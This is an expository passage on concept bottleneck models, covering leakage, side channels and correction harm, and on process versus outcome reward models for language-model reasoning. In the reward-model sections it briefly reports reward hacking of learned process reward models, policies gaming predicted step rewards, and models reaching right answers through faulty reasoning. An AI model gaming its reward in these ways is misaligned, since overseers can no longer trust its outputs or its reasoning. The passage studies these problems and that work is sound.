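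An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative about the verdict by design. Models that used unrounded scores still reached high accuracy, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding may not be enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together locate an input quite well. Parisini and colleagues, however, count a model as free of leakage by construction if it rounds its concepts and its two parts are trained independently. Independent training matters because a label predictor that has seen only true concepts has had no chance to learn what the encoder's mistakes reveal.

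### A penalty for everything else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The usual concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not penalise other information in the score. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy that objective.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, where $Z_j$ is the raw score for concept $j$. This is the information that the score carries about the input beyond the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty comes down to a squared distance from a fixed target, up to a constant factor:

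$$\gamma \sum_j \big(g_j(x) - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent.} \end{cases}$$

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every raw score. In the email filter, the raw scores behind 0.91 and 0.89 are about 2.31 and 2.09. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures most of the remaining gap.

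To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant features off the concept list and checked how well another network could recover them from the scores. The leakage columns below give the share of uncertainty about those features that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts did. The penalised models use the largest value of $\gamma$ tested.

| Dataset | Leakage: standard CBM | Leakage: with penalty | Correct verdicts: standard CBM | Correct verdicts: with penalty |
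|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the most worrying for an overseer. The standard model was almost always right even though the listed concepts had little bearing on its verdict, so reading them would have told an overseer almost nothing about how the model reached it. Almudévar and colleagues attribute the penalised models' lower accuracy to less reliance on information outside the concepts, so they do not regard it as a defect.

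The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs, and almost none on the everyday images. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is still hard for varied data. Concept accuracy fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

### The case for letting information through

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of an incomplete label set. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. If the model hides its estimate of the spread in the score for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that estimate without knowing it. In symbols, a label set is incomplete when

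$$I(Y; X \mid C) > 0,$$

meaning that the input still holds information about the verdict after someone knows every listed concept.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather control where the extra information goes than try to eliminate it. Concept lists in real use are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee everything that will matter. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and people won't use it.

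One way to do this is a side channel, a set of extra numbers $z$ that the label predictor receives alongside the concepts, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. Nobody names these numbers, and corrections leave them alone. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which for a model with a side channel are

$$\underbrace{I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid Z, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})}_{\text{localisation}}$$

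where $C_{-i}$ stands for all the concepts except $i$. Sufficiency means that the side channel holds everything relevant that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that what concept $i$ contributes to the verdict sits in its own score, where a correction can reach it, and not in the side channel.

Estimating these quantities is hard, so training uses a substitute. It adds the loss that the model would have if a person had corrected every concept:

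$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(c, z),\, y)\big].$$

The side channel then has to be useful in combination with true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga expects this to lead to localisation, because reading a concept from where it is already encoded is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This hypothesis about how networks learn has some experimental support but no proof.

The test used birds with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with a side channel of 500 numbers, trained with a heavy weight on $L_{\text{int}}$, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the verdicts of both. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5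 for two independent CBMs with different random starting points. The side-channel model trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the side-channel model uses the named concepts in roughly the normal way, but much weaker evidence that those concepts explain the verdict. Five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect on the verdict without any of them reaching the top five, and the additional 26 points of accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 concepts.

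Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, whether or not it leaks. That seems to confuse explaining a bird's true species with explaining the model's verdict. A leak-free model with 22 concepts can't account for the true species of every bird, but anyone can reproduce its verdict from the displayed concept values. Those values are no longer enough once the model has a side channel. The side channel is probably the better choice for someone who only wants the best identification, but anyone who wants to know whether the verdict depends on something not shown has a reason to accept the lower accuracy.

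Extra capacity doesn't always make up for a missing concept either. On their robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues tried a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Some kinds of foot appeared only in the test images. A small classifier trained on the robots with these unfamiliar feet could identify the foot shape from the lists with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the familiar robots were between 30% and 90% accurate. The information had leaked into the lists, but not in a form that the label predictor could reliably use.

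### Correct labels, worse verdicts

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, ask whether benign leakage is really safe for someone making corrections. For a set $K$ of corrected concepts, let $\hat{c}^{(K)}$ contain the true values for the concepts in $K$ and the model's predictions for the rest. They define intervention harm as the resulting change in average loss:

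$$\eta(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\hat{c}^{(K)}, z),\, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\hat{c}, z),\, y)\big].$$

If $\eta(K)$ is positive, true corrections have made the verdicts worse on average.

They prove in Theorem 1 that sufficiency and localisation put no limit on this harm. For any amount of harm, they can construct a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, but still exceeds that amount when a person corrects its concept.

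The construction works with an email filter that predicts a risk score. Let $C$ be 1 if a message has time pressure, and let $U$ be 1 if it has an infected attachment, for which there is no label. Each is as likely as not, and the true risk is $Y = C + 10U$. The encoder gets $C$ wrong in a fraction $p = 0.01$ of messages. The side channel does not store the attachment directly. It stores whether the attachment differs from the predicted label:

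$$Z = \hat{C} \oplus U, \qquad f(c, z) = c + 10\,(c \oplus z),$$

where $a \oplus b$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they are equal. By comparing $Z$ with the predicted label, the label predictor recovers $U$ perfectly.

Suppose a message has both time pressure and an infected attachment, so its true risk is 11, but the encoder misses the time pressure. Then $\hat{C} = 0$ and $Z = 1$, and the filter predicts 10, which is off by 1. If a reader corrects the label to 1, $Z$ is still 1 and no longer differs from the label, so the filter treats the message as having no infected attachment. It then predicts a risk of 1, which is off by 10.

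The filter is wrong about the same 1% of messages before and after the corrections, but its errors are larger afterwards, so the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. With a general number $b$ in place of 10, the harm is $(b^2 - 1)\,p$, which grows without limit as $b$ does. The concepts fall short of sufficiency only by the uncertainty about whether the encoder has made a mistake, which is about 0.08 bits here and shrinks towards zero as $p$ does.

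The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. This filter has a single concept, so correcting it amounts to correcting everything, and $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise the filter heavily. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor matters too. The theorem does show that meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

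### Stopping halfway

Few people will correct every concept, and correcting only some of them can make the verdict worse, even without leakage. For example, the filter from the previous section weights payment details, mismatched address and time pressure at 2, 2 and 1. Suppose a legitimate message has true labels $(1, 0, 0)$ and the encoder gets all three wrong.

| Corrections so far | Labels | Probability of fraud |
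|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 1) | 0.62 |
| Payment details | (1, 1, 1) | 0.92 |
| Mismatched address as well | (1, 0, 1) | 0.62 |
| Time pressure as well | (1, 0, 0) | 0.38 |

Correcting all of the encoder's mistakes fixes the verdict, but a reader who stops after the first correction raises the filter's confidence in the wrong answer, because that mistake had been partly cancelling the others.

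Verghese and colleagues think that something similar happens on a larger scale in trained models. The label predictor learns to combine the side channel with the encoder's usual concept predictions, including their mistakes. A partly corrected list creates a combination that was rare or absent in training. $L_{\text{int}}$ doesn't solve this, because it covers only lists in which every concept is correct.

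Their additional loss covers the steps in between. Training picks a random set $K$ of concepts that are already correct, picks one more concept $i$, and penalises the model if correcting it raises the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{K \cup \{i\}} - \ell_K)\big].$$

Of the three corrections in the table, only the first is penalized, because it raises the loss by about 1.6. The penalty can adjust the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

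Verghese and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. Harm tended to be greater when the list left more about the species unexplained. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders included at least one state worse than no correction. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced this to 51.4%. It also reduced the average worst harm during correction by 92.6%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

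An order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point. A rise of 0.0054 means the probability the model gives to the right species typically falls by about half a percent. Harm on this scale would hardly matter to a birdwatcher, though an average over thousands of photographs can hide large losses on a few. With the new loss, about half of the orders still went through a harmful state.

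Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change what happens to the side channel instead. In Theorem 1, the damage occurs because $Z$ stays fixed while the label changes. Their model learns how concepts and side-channel numbers vary together, so a correction updates both. For one concept and one side-channel number, both as raw scores, the expected update is

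$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{c}, z)}{\text{Var}(\hat{c})}\,(c - \hat{c}).$$

Marcou and colleagues report that their design predicted better than competing designs when the lists of bird and animal concepts were incomplete, and that correcting concepts still worked. But the side-channel numbers have no names, so a person who corrects a concept also changes values they can't interpret.

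### Testing what the verdict depends on

The verdict depends only on the displayed concepts if the model rounds them before computing the verdict, its two parts are trained independently, and it has no side channel. An overseer can then recompute the verdict from the display. In any other design, "time pressure: present" means that a score crossed a threshold. If the concept labels have a good record of accuracy, the message probably does hurry the reader, but the overseer still can't tell from this whether time pressure affected the verdict.

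A concept shown to the overseer may have no influence on the verdict. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on "has knees" in their robot model to be zero or more, a rule that a well-meaning expert might have chosen. The true weight was negative, so training set it to zero. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and a routine check would have passed the model. But the encoder got knees wrong more often than any other concept, and correcting that label no longer affected the verdict. Correcting every concept now raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Changing one concept at a time and checking whether the verdict changes would reveal a label with no influence.

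The easiest test for leakage needs no true labels. Skirzyński and colleagues gave each model its own concept predictions back, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding changes no displayed label, so a model that uses only the labels should stay as accurate. For models whose concepts came from automatic methods, accuracy usually dropped, and by about as much as when the researchers entered the true labels. Most of the accuracy lost by "correcting" those models therefore came from removing the decimals.

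If true concepts are available for a sample, an overseer can repeat Margeloiu and colleagues' test of whether predicted concepts forecast the verdict better than true ones. Debole and colleagues make this test more sensitive by starting with the concepts least relevant to the verdict and adding the others in order of increasing relevance. If the predicted concepts do better at any point, that is a sign of leakage. Parisini and colleagues' score can then help identify the concepts responsible.

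If true corrections make an ordinary CBM's verdicts worse, Parisini and colleagues take that as proof of leakage, provided the label predictor isn't too simple for the task. Improvement is only weak evidence against leakage, and in concept embedding models the leakier model sometimes responds better to corrections. The test should also check verdicts when only some concepts have been corrected, using several random orders, because a model can pass with every concept corrected and still fail after two or three corrections.

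None of these checks on the concept scores will catch a side channel, because rounding or correcting the scores doesn't remove it. An overseer could instead take two cases with identical displayed concepts, swap their side channels and see whether the verdicts change.

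## Does supervising each step work better than supervising the answer?

The steps in a language model's reasoning change from problem to problem, unlike a fixed list of concepts, so a process reward model (PRM) has to judge steps that nobody has seen before. Supporters of step supervision expect it to produce more correct answers, fewer reasoning mistakes, and easier human oversight. These are separate claims, and in several experiments the reasoning improved but the number of correct answers barely rose.

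### Scoring a solution

An outcome reward model reads a problem $q$ and a complete solution $x$ and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A PRM gives a probability for every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two as

$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \text{PRM}\big([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t\big),$$

where $x_{1:t-1}$ stands for the steps before step $t$. Each step in the training data has a label $y_t$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training usually minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for a concept encoder.

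Some newer PRMs write a short critique of each step before scoring it. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call these generative PRMs.

What makes a step right is less obvious than what makes an answer right. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition, and proposes two axioms: the final answer is right if every step is right, and wrong if any step is wrong. It follows that a step is right whenever at least one correct solution contains it. But real solutions break the second axiom. For example, one solution includes the faulty step that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reaches the correct answer of 12.

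To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose Ana has 3 packs of 12 pencils, gives away 8, and shares the rest equally among 4 friends. Each friend should get 7. A model makes a mistake in the second step, and a PRM gives these scores:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.95 |
| 36 − 8 = 24 | 0.20 |
| 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | 0.90 |

The product is 0.17, the minimum is 0.20, and the last score is 0.90. Using the last score is clearly a bad idea here, because it is high only because the last step, 24 ÷ 4 = 6, is correct by itself. Using it makes more sense with the PRM that Uesato and colleagues trained, which estimates at each step whether everything so far is right and so should give the last step a low score too.

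Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is right. This slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while three steps scored at 0.85 have a product of 0.61, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scored lower. Ranking by the minimum step score would put the longer solution first. In practice the choice hardly mattered, as using the product selected a right answer for 78.2% of problems and using the minimum did so for 77.6%.

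Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up instead. Ana's solution then earns 2.05 out of a possible 3, a high score for a wrong answer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A 100-step solution whose steps are each right 99% of the time has 99 right steps on average, but only a 37% chance of no mistakes. Training on the product would reward the right thing, but the model would learn very slowly at first. If steps are right 95% of the time, the training signal from the product is about 0.6% as strong as the signal from the sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

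### Who marks the steps?

Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted all earlier steps as right, and the mistaken step and all later ones as wrong. Removing about 20% of the data, mostly from annotators who disagreed with others too often, left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

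Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, in a dataset called PRM800K. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because that might have biased them towards one method. They stopped at the first wrong step. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 test solutions.

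Most solutions in PRM800K were selected because the current PRM rated them highly even though their final answer was wrong. In a smaller simulation, a label on a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. But because of this selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K reached the right answer, so the labellers had few chances to mark mistakes like Tyrion's, which don't make the final answer wrong.

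Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the idea: if continuations from a step often reach the right answer, the step is probably sound. The label is

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{\text{continuations after step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{continuations tried}}.$$

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from Ana's first step end with 7 pencils. Only 1 of 8 from her second step does, because it happens to correct the mistake. The labels for the two steps are 0.75 and 0.125. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its PRM to predict these fractions instead of turning them into yes-or-no labels.

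Running continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. One shortcut, which Zheng and colleagues describe as divide and conquer, is to start at the middle step. If continuations from there succeed, the first mistake probably comes later, so the search moves to the second half. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success after each step, and treats a sharp fall in the estimate as the sign of a mistake.

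All these labels measure the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to estimating labels from continuations.

Formal proof software avoids that problem where it applies. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses the labels to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. This verifier can still make mistakes that Lean would not. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses this difference between predicting that a step is right and checking it with a program, partly because a policy can learn to game the prediction.

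### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision in 2022, on grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and also counted solutions that reached the right answer but contained a mistake in the working. An answer key makes only the first kind of error easy to catch.

For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. Either the most common answer won, or a reward model helped choose one.

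| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Mistakes behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
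| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions counts as process supervision here, because people supplied the steps. It produced about as many right answers as rewarding final answers did, but far fewer of its right answers came from faulty steps. Rewarding final answers took much less human effort, because people had to supply only a few characters per problem instead of a full solution.

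More surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time, even though those training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, training on final answers had an effect close to that of process supervision.

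The figures for reasoning mistakes are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw would lower the table's 3.4% estimate to zero, and counting those that either rater saw would raise it to 6.8%. The last four rows are therefore too close to rank on reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also expected the two kinds of supervision to differ more outside mathematics. In a word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps. But for their assistant trained on user satisfaction, a bad step can raise the reward.

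### Choosing the best of many solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clear advantage on harder problems. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A reward model picked the solution it rated highest, a method called best-of-$n$, and a program checked the final answer. The process reward model (PRM), which was trained on step labels, picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

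The PRM's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong one that it scored highest. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

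The main comparison was not quite fair because the outcome reward model had learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the PRM's solutions had been selected to be instructive. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. The large PRM also supplied outcome labels, accepting a solution only if every step looked right. These worked better than labels based on the final answer, which suggests that part of the trouble with answer checking is that it rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But step labels still did better than these stricter outcome labels, so their advantage must also come from showing where the mistake is.

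Lightman and colleagues think the amount of supervision explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in answers between step and outcome supervision. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

OpenAI, which did the work, drew broader conclusions from it. Safety methods sometimes make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says process supervision has a negative alignment tax "at least in the math domain", meaning that it makes the model more capable there. It also says process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiments did not test this second claim. The researchers trained reward models to choose among solutions,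 but never used the scores to train the model that wrote them. They also graded only final answers, so the results can't show how many of the chosen solutions had faulty reasoning.

The PRM accepted some wrong solutions, including one to the following problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted only five favourable outcomes because it left out the second ball of the right colour in Bob's bag, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3.

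### DeepSeek goes without step labels

A model can become very accurate at mathematics without step labels. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards from fixed rules that checked its final answers, not from a learned reward model. It had no human-written reasoning to imitate in this training. R1-Zero solved 95.9% of a 500-problem selection from MATH on the first attempt, whereas the 2023 PRM reached 78.2% by choosing from 1,860 attempts per problem. R1-Zero started from a much stronger base model, so this doesn't show that outcome supervision is better.

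According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gave them up because it was hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The team also found that a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it adds work. These reasons did not come from a controlled comparison, but others had similar trouble with step judgments. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing PRMs usually failed on mathematics harder than the standard datasets, and did worse than language models asked to criticise each step.

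DeepSeek's approach needs a reliable way to check results. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check is hard to build for tasks such as writing, where they relied on human examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Ought's original argument for supervising process was about tasks like these, which have no outcomes to train on. But these are also the tasks where people will find it hardest to agree on what a correct step is.

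### When are final answers enough?

Final answers contain some information about steps, because good steps lead to right answers more often. Two theoretical papers seem to reach opposing conclusions about how much data it takes to extract that information.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, treat an outcome as the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. Learning the rewards is then like estimating prices from receipts that show only totals, which can work if the same items turn up in enough different baskets. Suppose there are $n$ solutions of $T$ steps each. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the estimate based on the learned step rewards. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

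$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The important quantity is $C$, which measures how well the data covers what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. If $C$ is modest, outcome labels need more data than step labels only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, such as $T^3$, and not exponentially.

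The result assumes that the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$, and that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the step taken. It also depends heavily on different solutions passing through the same situations. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a particular choice at each of 20 steps. If the choices don't affect which situations come up later, $C$ is 2. If solutions never reach the same situation again once they diverge, the ratio for the complete solution is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

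Language models are closer to the second case. If the situation is all the text so far, two solutions never reach the same situation again once they differ by a word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a training method that works word by word. Their theorem therefore offers little reassurance about language models unless differently worded solutions can count as the same situation.

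They also prove that when labels come from continuations, the success rate after a step is sometimes a poor reward, but the change in the success rate is always a valid one. For example, suppose approach A gives the right answer 80% of the time whatever the model does next. Approach B leads to a choice between a step that always works and one that always fails. The model currently picks at random between the two approaches and between these two steps, so its overall success rate is 65%.

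| Path | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Approach B, then the step that works | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1.0 |

Training on the success rates would favour A, while training on the changes would favour B, which is better. The changes always add up to the improvement over the model's current success rate, so maximising them maximises success. In theory, outcome checks are therefore enough to build an ideal process reward, if the estimates are accurate and cover the situations a policy can reach.

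Emadi does treat differently worded solutions as the same situation when they express the same content, so that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as one. The question is then how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ was good or bad. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the two cases look immediately after the step, and let each later step preserve at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. Keeping the total error below $\epsilon$ takes at least

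$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,T-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, as long as the remaining signal $\eta^{\,T-t}\Delta^2$ is no more than 1. The number grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With a fixed amount of data, outcomes are informative only about steps within roughly

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the answer, which Emadi calls the critical horizon. A million outcomes with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ reach back about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$, but only 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps less than it might seem, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, then 500 continuations are worth only 5 independent ones.

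The bound assumes that $\eta$ is below 1 at every step, that the future depends only on the current content, and that the good and bad cases differ only at step $t$. The horizon also depends on the model's reliability. If nobody can repair a wrong step and each later step is right with probability $p$, then $\eta$ is at most $p$ under Emadi's definitions. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the limit in the example from about 110 steps to about 1,150, so better models may need step labels less.

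The two papers are compatible. Emadi notes that the coverage ratio in this setting grows exponentially with length, so Jia and colleagues' proof that outcomes suffice does not apply. Whether outcomes are enough for a given task depends on how often solutions pass through shared situations and how quickly the effect of a mistake fades. Neither paper settles this for language models in general.

Emadi's test also uses only the pattern of right and wrong outcomes. A language model that can already do arithmetic can detect the mistake in "36 − 8 = 24" without any outcome data. This may be why the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues learned to judge steps so well.

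When step labels are necessary, Emadi works out where to put them. A check in the middle of a solution shortens the distance information has to travel. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best for the step farthest from a check. A 300-step solution with a horizon of 110 steps would need at least two checks, about 100 steps apart.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

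*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* presents TIPS, a method that uses what a language model already knows. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks every step right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only this last prediction. Checking the steps carefully should make the prediction more likely to be right, so the reward should also reinforce careful checking.

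The researchers tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. All the results below come from versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and are scored out of 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only instructions to check the steps | 63.8 |
| Labels from continuations | 61.7 |
| Outcome labels, AutoPSV | 28.6 with 3,200 solutions, 45.3 with 197,000 |
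| Outcome labels, TIPS | 77.7 with 3,200 solutions |

Training on labels from continuations did no better than asking the untrained model. A version of TIPS built on a reasoning model scored 85.2, up from 60.3 before training. It beat much larger models, including GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4, but not o1-mini at 87.9. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it used a different base model, so its score is weak evidence of how useful human labels are.

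The paper gives a theoretical reason for the result. Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels and $D$ the true outcome. Let $R$ be what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If $P_e$ is its error rate on outcomes and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the model predicts it well, and the steps largely determine it. If the model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, predicts it with 10% error, and the step labels fully determine it, the reasoning contains at least 0.53 bits about those labels. But a model could meet this bound by concluding only that there is a mistake somewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model finds the mistake,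 so the evidence for that comes from ProcessBench.

The inequality also suggests that the method should struggle when a model can guess outcomes from superficial clues or when a task can succeed despite bad steps. In those cases, learning to predict outcomes may not improve the model's judgment of steps. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns, the share of first mistakes that the two Qwen3-4B models found rose by only 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points.

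### Sounder reasoning at the same accuracy

The clearest evidence that step supervision can improve reasoning without changing the answers comes from chess. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write an analysis of a position and then choose the best move. Strong chess programs can check much of this analysis, so the researchers needed neither human labels nor a learned PRM.

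They first trained each model to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis considers three moves. For each one, it states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how the game might continue, and how likely the player is to win. Because every claim has a set place in the text, a simple program can extract it and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a chess engine. The reward in reinforcement learning is

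$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the analysis counts. The weights $w_k$ change during training. If $\mu_k$ is the recent average score on claims of type $k$, the weight is proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/\tau}$, with a minimum so that no type drops out. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 0.5$ and only two types, average scores of 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on win rates would give win rates 73% of the weight.

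Kim and colleagues compared this method, verifiable process supervision, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the move. Both started from the same imitation-trained model.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Continuation matches engine | Move fits own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.721 |
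| Qwen3-8B, verified steps | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome only | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, verified steps | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.985 |

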